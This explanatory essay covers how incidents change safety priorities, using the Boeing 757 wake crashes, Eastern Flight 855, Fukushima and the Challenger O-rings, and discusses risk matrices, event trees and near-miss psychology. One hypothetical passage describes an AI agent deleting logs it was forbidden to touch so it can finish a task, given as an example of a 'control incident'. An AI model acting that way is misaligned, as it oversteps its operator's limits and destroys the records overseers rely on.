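# How incidents change which risks get priority in AI safety and other high-hazard technologies

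## What hazards, incidents and risk priorities are

Organizations that run dangerous technologies, such as airlines and AI companies, know of more things that could go wrong than they have the money and staff to deal with. Setting safety priorities means deciding which to deal with first. The order often changes only after someone gets hurt, as in the well-documented case of the Boeing 757 airliner.

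Every aircraft leaves spinning columns of air behind it, called wake turbulence, and a small plane that flies into them can go out of control. In September 1990 two researchers measured the Boeing 757's wake for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Had Data on Jet Wake Dangers in ’91*. Skilled pilots also reported that they had almost lost control behind a 757 while keeping the prescribed distance. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, recounts that those reports never reached the FAA officials who could have acted on them. In December 1992 the FAA's top scientist, Robert Machol, warned that the wake might cause a "major crash" if the agency did nothing. Eleven days later eight people died in a crash at Billings, Montana, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, and a year after that another five died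 at Santa Ana, California. The week after the Santa Ana crash, the head of the FAA told controllers nationwide to start warning small planes about 757s. The agency told the Los Angeles Times, for *Tower Warnings Ordered on 757s’ Turbulence* (1993), that it had had indications of the problem since February.

The FAA had measurements and a written warning from its own scientist, but it issued a fairly inexpensive instruction to controllers only after a second fatal crash. Why did the crash prompt action when the earlier evidence had not, and how much should one crash raise a hazard's priority?

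### The terms and their borders

The 757's wake was a *hazard*, a condition or capability that could cause harm, whether or not it ever has. The *risk* combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. The same wake is a small risk to a jumbo jet and a large one to a business jet landing close behind. Many organisations keep a *risk register*, a list of their known hazards with a rating, an owner and planned measures for each.

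An *incident* is an unwanted event in which a safeguard failed or someone or something was harmed. An *accident* is an incident that caused serious harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of safeguards or luck. A *precursor* is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to an accident.

Usage of these terms varies, most of all for "precursor". The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) defines precursors broadly as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reserves the word for events above a certain severity. A high threshold can miss dangerous events that nobody anticipated, but a low one can produce so many false alarms that staff stop believing the reporting system is worth the effort.

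Some events fit more than one definition. In May 1983 Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, with 172 people aboard, lost all three engines between Miami and the Bahamas. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted one engine and landed, according to *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. Nobody was hurt, so apart from the damaged engines this was a near miss. The NTSB nevertheless called it an accident in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984). Anyone who counts accidents across industries has to check how each industry defines them.

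A single event can be an incident, a near miss and a precursor. *Zeebrugge ferry disaster, 30 years on* (Holmes, 2017) describes how the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. If a ferry sailed with its bow doors open and the water happened to stay out, the crossing would be an incident because a safeguard failed, a near miss because only luck prevented harm, and a precursor because open doors are the first step towards capsizing. Quite possibly nobody aboard would notice anything.

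An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer, not only by producing text. Suppose an operator forbids an agent to touch the logs that record its actions, but the agent runs short of disk space and deletes some of them to finish a job. Nobody loses anything, but this is still an incident because a safeguard failed. More specifically, it is a *control incident*: an event in which an AI agent, without anyone telling it to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight.

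Most official definitions of an incident would leave out the deletion of the logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions. Those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, though both count certain breaches of legal rights as harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm", and California's law covers some deceptive behaviour by a model before any harm occurs. If the deletion later turns out to have mattered, a regulator that collects only cases of actual harm will have no record of it.

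It is harder to tell whether the deletion was a precursor, because that depends on knowing what sequence of events would lead to a catastrophe. Engineers can list many of the ways a reactor might melt down, but nobody has an agreed list of the ways an AI agent might cause a catastrophe, so the same rule-breaking could be the first step toward one or lead to nothing worse. The National Academy of Engineering committee anticipated this problem for new technologies in general and thought it might be impossible to define a reportable precursor precisely for them.

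### Ranking hazards before anything has happened

The international risk-management standard, ISO 31000, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then to spend effort in proportion to the expected harm, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Impact and likelihood are difficult to estimate.

A *risk matrix* avoids this problem by using categories. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each box has a rating such as low, medium or high. Staff put each hazard in a box and read off the rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

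A simple example shows how a risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. In this example, "likely" means a chance above 10% a year and "major" means a loss above $10 million. A hazard rates high if it is both, medium if it is only one, and low if it is neither. A 9% chance of losing $9 million rates low, with an expected loss of $810,000 a year, while a 12% chance of losing $1 million rates medium, with an expected loss of only $120,000. The matrix also gives very different risks the same rating. A 9% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $11 million both rate medium, although the expected loss from the first is about 80,000 times larger.

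Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when more severe risks tend to be less likely. This is a problem in high-hazard industries, where the worst accidents tend to be the rarest. Two people can also put the same risk in different boxes, because severity is partly a matter of judgement. Cox advised using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them.

Another method is to ask experts. Saeri and colleagues did this for AI with a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. The five most severe averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, too close for their order to mean much. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe within five years, assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, differed more. They were 21.5% for AI systems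 with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, though the confidence intervals still overlap (16.9 to 26.4 and 8.9 to 18.1).

"Catastrophe" in that study could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which are not equally severe. Saeri and colleagues treat the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Recent news also influences expert rankings. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) discusses how an expert might give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure and so overestimate its likelihood compared with less dramatic but more common failures.

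### A small event tree, and what a shared cause does to it

In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts break a possible accident into steps, estimate a probability for each and combine them, so experts don't have to guess the chance of the whole accident. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. The study relied on two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard holds or fails.

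Suppose a cooling pump in a chemical plant stops once every 10 years. An automatic shutdown should then act, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, a relief valve should open, but that fails 1 time in 50.

| After the pump stops | Chance | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown works | 99 in 100 | about once in 10 years |
| Shutdown fails, valve works | 1/100 × 49/50 = 0.0098 | about once in 1,020 years |
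| Both fail: accident | 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.0002 | once in 50,000 years |

The middle row is a near miss, which happens 49 times for every accident. A company with 100 such plants would see a near miss about every ten years and an accident about every 500. This difference in frequency is much of the reason for recording near misses.

The bottom row is right only if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of the shutdown's failures has a cause that also disables the valve, such as a shared power supply or a technician who services both and has misread the manual. Each safeguard, tested by itself, still fails as often as before. But both fail together about 1.17 times in 1,000 instead of 0.2, and the accident happens about once in 8,500 years. If every shutdown failure also disabled the valve, the accident would happen once in 1,000 years, and the second safeguard would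 add nothing. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The NRC keeps a database of these failures at US nuclear plants, which includes components that had not yet failed but would have done so when needed.

Flight 855 was a common-cause failure. Having three engines protects an aircraft against losing one, provided they fail separately. Each engine had a magnetic plug in its oil system, which mechanics periodically removed to check for metal particles. They had put the plugs back without seals on all three engines, and the oil leaked out. Eastern had already had 12 oil-loss incidents on this type of engine in under two years. The NTSB found that the FAA's inspector for the airline knew about all of them but treated each as one mechanic's lapse and accepted discipline or retraining as the remedy. He did not see the incidents together as a major safety problem.

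Analysts can use records like those to test a model's assumptions. The National Academy of Engineering committee pointed out that if two failures occur together more often than the event tree predicts, they are probably not independent.

For AI, the assumption of independence looks weak. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues regard as "rarely justified", since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Defences can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) mainly argues that stacking several safety techniques on one AI system helps only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. An event tree also needs someone to list the failures in advance, and nobody can be sure the list is complete for a system that works in open-ended settings. Still, Jackson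 and colleagues note that two risk models can produce very different estimates of annual damage but rank the same safety measure as most helpful. Agreement on the ranking may be enough for setting priorities.

### Score and priority

All these methods produce a score. A hazard's *priority*, as distinct from its score, is the money, staff, time, testing and rules it actually receives. Machol's warning of a major crash amounted to a high score, but the 757's wake had a low priority for another year.

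A hazard's priority can reasonably differ from its risk score. Suppose one hazard costs $10 million in an average year, and spending $1 million would cut that loss by 1%. Another costs $2 million, and the same spending would cut the loss by half. The first has the higher score, but the second should get the money, because spending it there saves $1 million a year instead of $100,000. Spending in proportion to expected harm would favor the first.

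In other cases the gap is harder to justify or explain. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts which three risks worried them most, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th, but it ranked 20th out of 24 by severity. Who answered may explain part of the difference, because experts scored severity only for risks in their own field, while all of them could vote on which risks worried them most. The researchers suggest that risks outside people's own field may have been more salient to them, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

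### Evidence and attention

An incident can raise a hazard's priority by providing *evidence* that the harm is more likely or more severe than analysts had thought. It can also raise the priority by drawing *attention* to the hazard. Managers, legislators and reporters start asking about it, and more resources go to it, even if analysts' estimates of the risk haven't changed. A sudden, visible harm that draws attention in this way is called a *focusing event*.

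A rough way to separate the evidence an incident provides from the pressure it creates is to ask whether an analyst who read the technical findings but no newspapers would change their estimate of the risk. After Santa Ana, the estimate would have changed a little, since a second fatal crash within about a year made it harder to call the first a fluke. But the FAA already knew about the wake measurements, Machol's warning, the deaths at Billings and indications that the mid-size 757 produced as much turbulence as a Boeing 747. Santa Ana probably added mostly pressure, though the order to controllers was overdue.

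An incident can also provide plenty of evidence but get hardly any attention. Eastern's 12 oil leaks killed nobody, and neither did the agent that deleted its logs. An analyst might learn more from either than from a widely reported crash whose cause everyone already understood.

After a serious accident, the two are difficult to separate even when people try, because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. The National Academy of Engineering committee thought this bias partly explained why risk assessments made before and after an accident so often disagree. A team that re-scores a hazard in the week after a crash is likely to raise the probability more than the facts justify, and to record the whole increase as if the evidence supported it. A register entry dated before the crash offers some protection against this bias, because whoever wrote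 it did not know the outcome.

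## Why known hazards go without resources until they cause harm

A risk register describes rare accidents in words and numbers, but the managers who read it also have experience, usually many years in which the accident did not happen. Psychologists have found that people who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it more weight than its probability justifies, while people who learn the odds from experience tend to give it less. Managers who relied only on the register would therefore tend to overspend on rare accidents, but their experience may outweigh what they read. The danger from the Boeing 757's wake, for example, did not become a priority until after a second fatal crash, even though measurements and a written warning were on file.

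### Reading the odds or learning them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students in Israel pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half the students read each gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid before picking one to play for real.

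One of the six problems resembles a decision about a safeguard. Students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly smaller on average (3 points against 3.2), just as a safeguard can cost less than the accidents it prevents. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Over all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, each time in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes.

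Much of this comes from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times per button. An event with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven presses almost half the time. In the problem above, 12 students saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took it. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. The second half of their presses predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

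Later work found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average difference of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. When one option was certain, the difference was about 20 points, and it grew as the event became rarer. Deciding whether to pay for a safeguard is usually this kind of choice, between a certain cost and the risk of a rare loss. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared on one of the measures.

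Researchers disagree about whether any of the description-experience gap remains after they correct for small samples. Wulff and colleagues found that some of it did, while Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in *The reversed description-experience gap* that it reversed. If small samples explain the whole gap, a manager who studies the accident records of a hundred similar plants should weigh the hazard about right. If people underweight rare events even when their sample shows the true frequency, more records won't be enough. Either way, a manager who relies on personal experience has the small-sample problem, because nobody can collect a large sample of meltdowns from a single plant.

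Most managers have both a description of a risk and experience of it, and some experiments combine the two. In one, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. At first they tended to choose the certain loss, but in fewer than five rounds they preferred the gamble, although the odds had not changed. Someone who takes that gamble five times has a 77% chance of never losing, so these people mostly saw it end without a loss.

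Many years without an accident can lead a manager to discount a warning more than the evidence justifies. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100 a year and the manager puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting through 30 years without an accident is 74% if the engineer is right and 97% if the manager is right. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should, after 30 years without an accident, still give the engineer a 43% chance of being right. But the manager has lived through those years and only read the warning, so the years may be more persuasive. If a fault keeps recurring in that time without consequences, staff may stop regarding it as a fault, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

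The person who writes the register entry and the person who controls the budget may therefore disagree even if neither is wrong about the facts. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with vaccines. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while doctors know the same figure and also remember hundreds of children who were fine. The doctors' experience leads to the better decision in that example, but experience is a poor guide when an event is rare enough to be missing from what a person has seen and bad enough to account for most of the expected harm.

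### Flood insurance and availability

Once the rare event does happen, recent experience has the opposite effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit they called *availability*. A flood last spring comes to mind more easily than one 20 years ago, although both are in the same record.

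Flood insurance in the United States is a good test of this effect because little else changes when a flood occurs. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for a house that has flooded, and towns display maps of which properties lie in the flood plain. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked insurance in communities across the country before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its old level the year after. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. If another flood came, the same rise and fall followed.

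The floods, like the Santa Ana crash, drew a lot of attention but gave homeowners very little new information, since most communities have decades of flood records. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who made full use of 50 years of flood history, their beliefs did not follow the pattern in the real data. Television seems to have influenced insurance purchases. In towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance rose about a third as much as in the flooded towns. It rose by the same amount whether or not the two towns had similar flood histories, so viewers were apparently not working out what the news implied for their own homes.

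Availability may not be the whole explanation. Insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, perhaps because people who moved in after the flood never saw it. But the decline did not differ significantly between counties with many newcomers and counties with few. Some homeowners may also be right to cancel, because most pay 30 to 40% more than their expected flood damage. Buying a policy only in the years just after a flood is harder to defend, because neither the price nor the chance of another flood has changed.

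### What voters reward

Governments decide how much to spend before and after disasters partly by guessing what voters will reward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with every county's results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief, but on average it gained none for spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

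Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and depreciation. They based the first figure on a comparison of counties over time, in which 1% more preparedness spending ($6.7 million) was associated with about 0.1% less damage later (nearly $50 million).

The estimate is rough, because the standard error alone allows for anything from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in that first cycle. It is also an average over projects the government had already chosen, and Healy and Malhotra caution that additional projects may be worth less. Even the low end would justify the spending, but the $15 figure should not be applied to other safety budgets.

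Relief spending rose where disaster damage was greater, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew focused on failures to help the victims. So an incident can raise a hazard's priority while the extra money goes to relief rather than preparedness.

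Voters reward relief spending more than preparedness spending, even though preparedness is more effective, because the benefits of relief are more immediate and visible. Relief arrives soon after the disaster, often as a payment to a particular person. The benefits of preparedness may come years later, when the official who paid for it has left office, and voters cannot see the damage it prevented.

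However, voters may not be indifferent to prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69% wanted the government to put disaster prevention first, while 20% chose relief. The preference held after respondents had considered arguments for relief, and among groups who distrust government. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear much less about spending on prevention than on relief, because relief follows an event that is already in the news. They cite work showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

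In another survey with broadly similar results, Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people who oppose preparedness spending tend to lack information about its advantages, and that personal inexperience with disasters does not explain their opposition, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief* (2021).

People can favour prevention in a survey without giving anything up, so the election results are better evidence of what politicians can expect. But the two findings are compatible, because people may want prevention and still fail to reward it when they don't know who provided it. If so, a government that wants to prepare could benefit from publicising what it has built and which floods those works held back.

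### What organisations reward

Managers inside a company face a similar problem. Suppose two plant managers each have a corroded pipe. One spends $2 million to replace it. The other leaves it, with a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cost $200 million. Replacing the pipe saves $4 million a year on average, so it pays for itself in six months. But there is a 90% chance that the second pipe won't leak in the first five years. If it doesn't, the second manager will have the same safety record and will have spent $2 million less. A company that promotes people on results will therefore usually promote the second manager, even though the first made the better decision.

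*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how such habits sustain themselves. Managers who need better results quickly can push staff to work harder and let them skip maintenance and improvement. Output rises at once, but equipment and skills then deteriorate, output falls, and managers push harder still. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a study of one firm's efforts to improve two of its main processes, they found that the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the benefit strongly influenced whether the efforts succeeded. One firm is limited evidence, and its processes were not safety systems. Safety is likely to be a harder case, though, because the benefit of preventing a rare accident may never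 be visible.

Schedules add to the pressure. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) draws on accounts of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters to describe how organisations drift towards higher risk. Marais argues that safety and performance seem to conflict because managers measure performance over months but can observe safety only indirectly and over many years. Everyone notices a late launch the same day, but a launch that goes ahead with a somewhat higher chance of disaster will almost certainly look like a success. Over a longer period, she argues, much of the conflict goes away because an accident also ruins the schedule.

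Competition makes it difficult to take that longer view. If the company with the new pipe has a rival that kept its old pipe, the rival can charge less for as long as the old pipe holds. The company that bought the new pipe could go out of business before the rival's pipe fails. AI companies that race to release models have a similar reason to put off slow safety work. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage, which is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation of a hazard they could have dealt with themselves.

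### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the site. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. TEPCO based its calculation on an earthquake assessment that the Japanese government had published in 2002.

TEPCO's managers doubted that the government's assessment was reliable enough to justify building a seawall, which would have been expensive and taken years. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment's method first. The study was still unfinished on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of roughly the calculated height flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. The accident led to 44 deaths, mainly among sick and elderly people who had to evacuate from a local hospital, according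 to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

Japanese courts spent more than a decade considering whether the executives should have foreseen the tsunami. In the only criminal case, state-appointed lawyers argued that three former executives could have prevented the accident if they had acted on the estimate. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. One later died, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of the other two, ruling that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reported.

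In a civil suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ruled in 2022 that the 2002 assessment was scientifically reliable and that managers had a duty to act on it. The Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for swiftly building defences against a huge tsunami.

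Judges also disagreed about whether action would have helped. In a 2022 case about the government's liability, the Supreme Court found that a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. The real earthquake was far larger than the estimate assumed, and the sea came in from the east as well as the south-east. The District Court in the shareholders' case thought making the main buildings watertight could have averted the disaster.

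A court needs more certainty to punish someone than a manager needs to spend money. Suppose the doubters were largely right, and a 15-metre wave had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of disaster during a four-year study would then be 0.4%. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the expected loss from waiting for the study would be $800 million. That might not justify an expensive seawall that could turn out to be the wrong shape, but it could easily justify installing watertight doors and a spare generator on higher ground while the engineers finished their work.

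So the estimate did not have to be right, or even likely to be right, to justify spending some money on the hazard. But the same argument applies to every other hazard with an uncertain estimate and a terrible outcome, and TEPCO ran other plants with their own risk registers.

### The case for waiting

James Bagian, who worked on patient safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, defended managers in this position. He observed in *The Opportunity of Precursors* (Bagian, 2004) that people in any large project raise doubts about many things at the last minute, often so that nobody can hold them responsible later. The manager has to ask what data support each doubt and then decide, even if the data are poor. If the outcome is bad, people assume the decision was bad too, although a careful analysis may find that it was entirely appropriate.

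A made-up example shows how waiting can be right most of the time. Suppose a company receives 200 warnings a year. Two are correct, and each will lead to a $30 million accident if nobody acts. Acting on a warning costs $1 million, so acting on all of them would cost $200 million and prevent $60 million of harm. Doing nothing is cheaper. After the two accidents, however, investigators will find two written warnings that managers ignored, and few people will ask about the other 198. Hindsight bias will make the two seem to have stood out all along.

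Acting on too many warnings can also make people less safe. The Department of Veterans Affairs sends its hospitals alerts that describe a problem and set a deadline for fixing it. Bagian reports that staff found enough problems to issue 100 alerts a day, but that hospitals would soon have stopped paying attention. So the department scored the problems and sent only three or four alerts a month. Its leaders knew that a patient might be harmed by a problem they had left out, and that they would take the blame. Sending every alert would have protected the leaders but left each hospital to work out which ones mattered.

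### Telling neglect from reasonable deferral

The company with 200 warnings can do better than fixing everything or nothing by investigating each warning first. Suppose each investigation costs $50,000, and that they rule out 180 warnings and leave 20, including the two that are correct. The company would then spend $30 million, $10 million on investigations and $20 million on repairs, to prevent $60 million of harm. So whether a manager was right to set a warning aside depends a good deal on whether anyone investigated it first.

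Bagian describes one such check. The department received a report that a patient had been pinned to a magnetic resonance scanner. The "sandbags" used to keep him still were filled with magnetic particles instead of sand. There were no earlier reports of anything similar, so statistically it looked like a freak event. Staff visited hospitals anyway and found that related problems were common, with pens and paper clips flying out of pockets and sometimes hitting patients. The department then issued an alert. If the visits had turned up nothing, the department could have closed the matter with a good reason on record.

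A reasonable decision to defer action on a hazard has a recorded reason that new evidence can settle, such as "We are waiting for a survey of the seabed, due in March." New evidence usually can't settle "It has never happened here," because years without a rare event are likely even if the warning is correct. A reasonable deferral also has an owner, a review date, and a statement of what finding would lead to action. Without a review date, the deferral can last until the accident without anyone having to decide to run the risk.

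Another test is whether managers use a cheap stopgap. Doubt about a hazard can justify holding back an expensive permanent measure, but it seldom justifies holding back a cheap temporary one. If managers do neither, cost probably wasn't the real obstacle. Looking at many decisions together also helps, since any single deferral may have a good excuse. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, fewer than half of the events that staff analysed in depth once led to any action, which Bagian says made people cynical. Under a later system, all but 1% did. Some of those actions may have been token measures, and Bagian concedes that not every action is effective, but a rate near zero would suggest that the organisation investigates problems instead of fixing them.

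By these standards, the FAA neglected the hazard of the 757's wake, because it could have introduced an inexpensive warning to small planes while research continued. Eastern Air Lines failed in a different way. It responded promptly to each oil leak but never treated the underlying hazard as a separate priority.

Fukushima is an intermediate case. TEPCO was waiting on a question that new evidence could settle, and it had asked a competent body to settle it. The courts' final rulings make it hard to call the delay in building a seawall unlawful. The managers' failure to make the buildings watertight in the meantime is harder to defend, because for almost three years they had a tsunami estimate more than twice the height the plant could withstand.

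## Catching near misses and early warnings

TEPCO's managers had only a calculation as evidence of the risk. A near miss has already happened, so it should be harder to dismiss, but people often find it reassuring. In every near miss, something went wrong and something else prevented the harm. People can draw opposite conclusions depending on which they notice.

In the chemical plant from the earlier event tree, the shutdown should fail 1 time in 100 and the relief valve 1 time in 50. Suppose a company with 100 such plants has 20 pump stops in two years, and the shutdown fails in three of them. Each time, the valve opens and nobody gets hurt. These near misses suggest that the shutdown is unreliable and that the valve works well, but the evidence about the shutdown is much stronger. Three failures in 20 is 15 times the rate the designers assumed. Three successes are weak evidence about the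 valve, because even a valve that failed one time in five would open three times in a row about half the time. If the shutdown does fail that often, each plant will have an accident about once in 3,300 years instead of once in 50,000.

Still, it can be reasonable to find near misses reassuring. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suggests in *Warning, or False Alarm* (The Synergist, 2015) that people's reactions depend on what they already know. Safety professionals usually have a rough idea of how many near misses occur for each accident, so they take more near misses to mean that an accident has become more likely. Workers who don't know the ratio may reason that if a tank has almost exploded hundreds of times and never has, it probably won't, which is a sensible inference for someone with no other information. Sandman had not found a study that tested his idea.

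### How people react to near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager significantly lower after a failure, but about as highly after a near miss as after a success, in effect giving the manager credit for good luck.

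Dillon and Tinsley then had participants operate a simulated Mars rover. Everyone read data on how its wheels might fail, but only some also read about earlier near misses. One choice, which they described with Peter Madsen in the Harvard Business Review in 2011, involved a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm. Such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About 75% of those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

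Although a few safe trips could be a reason to think that 40% was too high, Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. If so, a hazard's rating in a risk register could stay the same while the managers who read it take more chances. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, which is focusing on the details of one case and overlooking how often such cases go wrong.

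How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked participants to make decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Some participants had expertise in these hazards and others had little. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards and were less likely to protect themselves. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one.

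A report on the chemical plant could therefore state that "the relief valve opened and prevented a release", or that "only the relief valve was left, and it fails one time in 50". Both are accurate, but the second is less likely to make readers complacent. It may not make them more careful than before, though. In Sandman's summary of the research, people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss.

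These experiments mostly used hypothetical decisions, and one with real money had a different result. In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), 160 people watched a wheel with 18 fields, one of which meant a large loss, and could buy insurance before each spin. After the wheel stopped right next to the losing field, people who set their own price for insurance in private did not change it significantly. In a market, buyers offered about 12% more for insurance after a near loss, so they became more cautious. Each person saw only about two near losses, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Participants could also see the exact odds, while a manager has to infer them.

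One near miss doesn't always make people complacent outside the laboratory either. Dillon describes research on South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only for it to miss the state. When Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions about evacuating again. A near miss is probably most likely to falsely reassure people when they don't know the odds and nobody has explained how close it came to disaster.

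### The Challenger O-rings

A long series of near misses can also lead people to accept a departure from a design or a rule because it keeps happening without harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and two rubber O-rings at each joint were meant to stop hot gas from escaping. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but engineers found erosion on a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more damage on later flights, though the joint held each time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, at first did not see that the joint was faulty,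 then did not correct it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

Officials even came to cite the damage as evidence of a safety margin. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He saw the erosion as a sign that something was wrong, and said nobody understood the joint well enough to predict how deep the next erosion would be.

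The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F, far below the 53°F of the coldest earlier launch. Engineers and managers discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference the night before, according to teaching material from the University of Waterloo. Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could freeze the rubber and trigger a disaster. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, recounts that Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

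The participants looked at the temperatures of the seven flights on which gas had damaged the O-rings in these joints. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The participants left out the 16 flights without damage because they believed those flights were irrelevant to the effect of temperature. The commission later plotted both groups, and the difference between them is easy to see.

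| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

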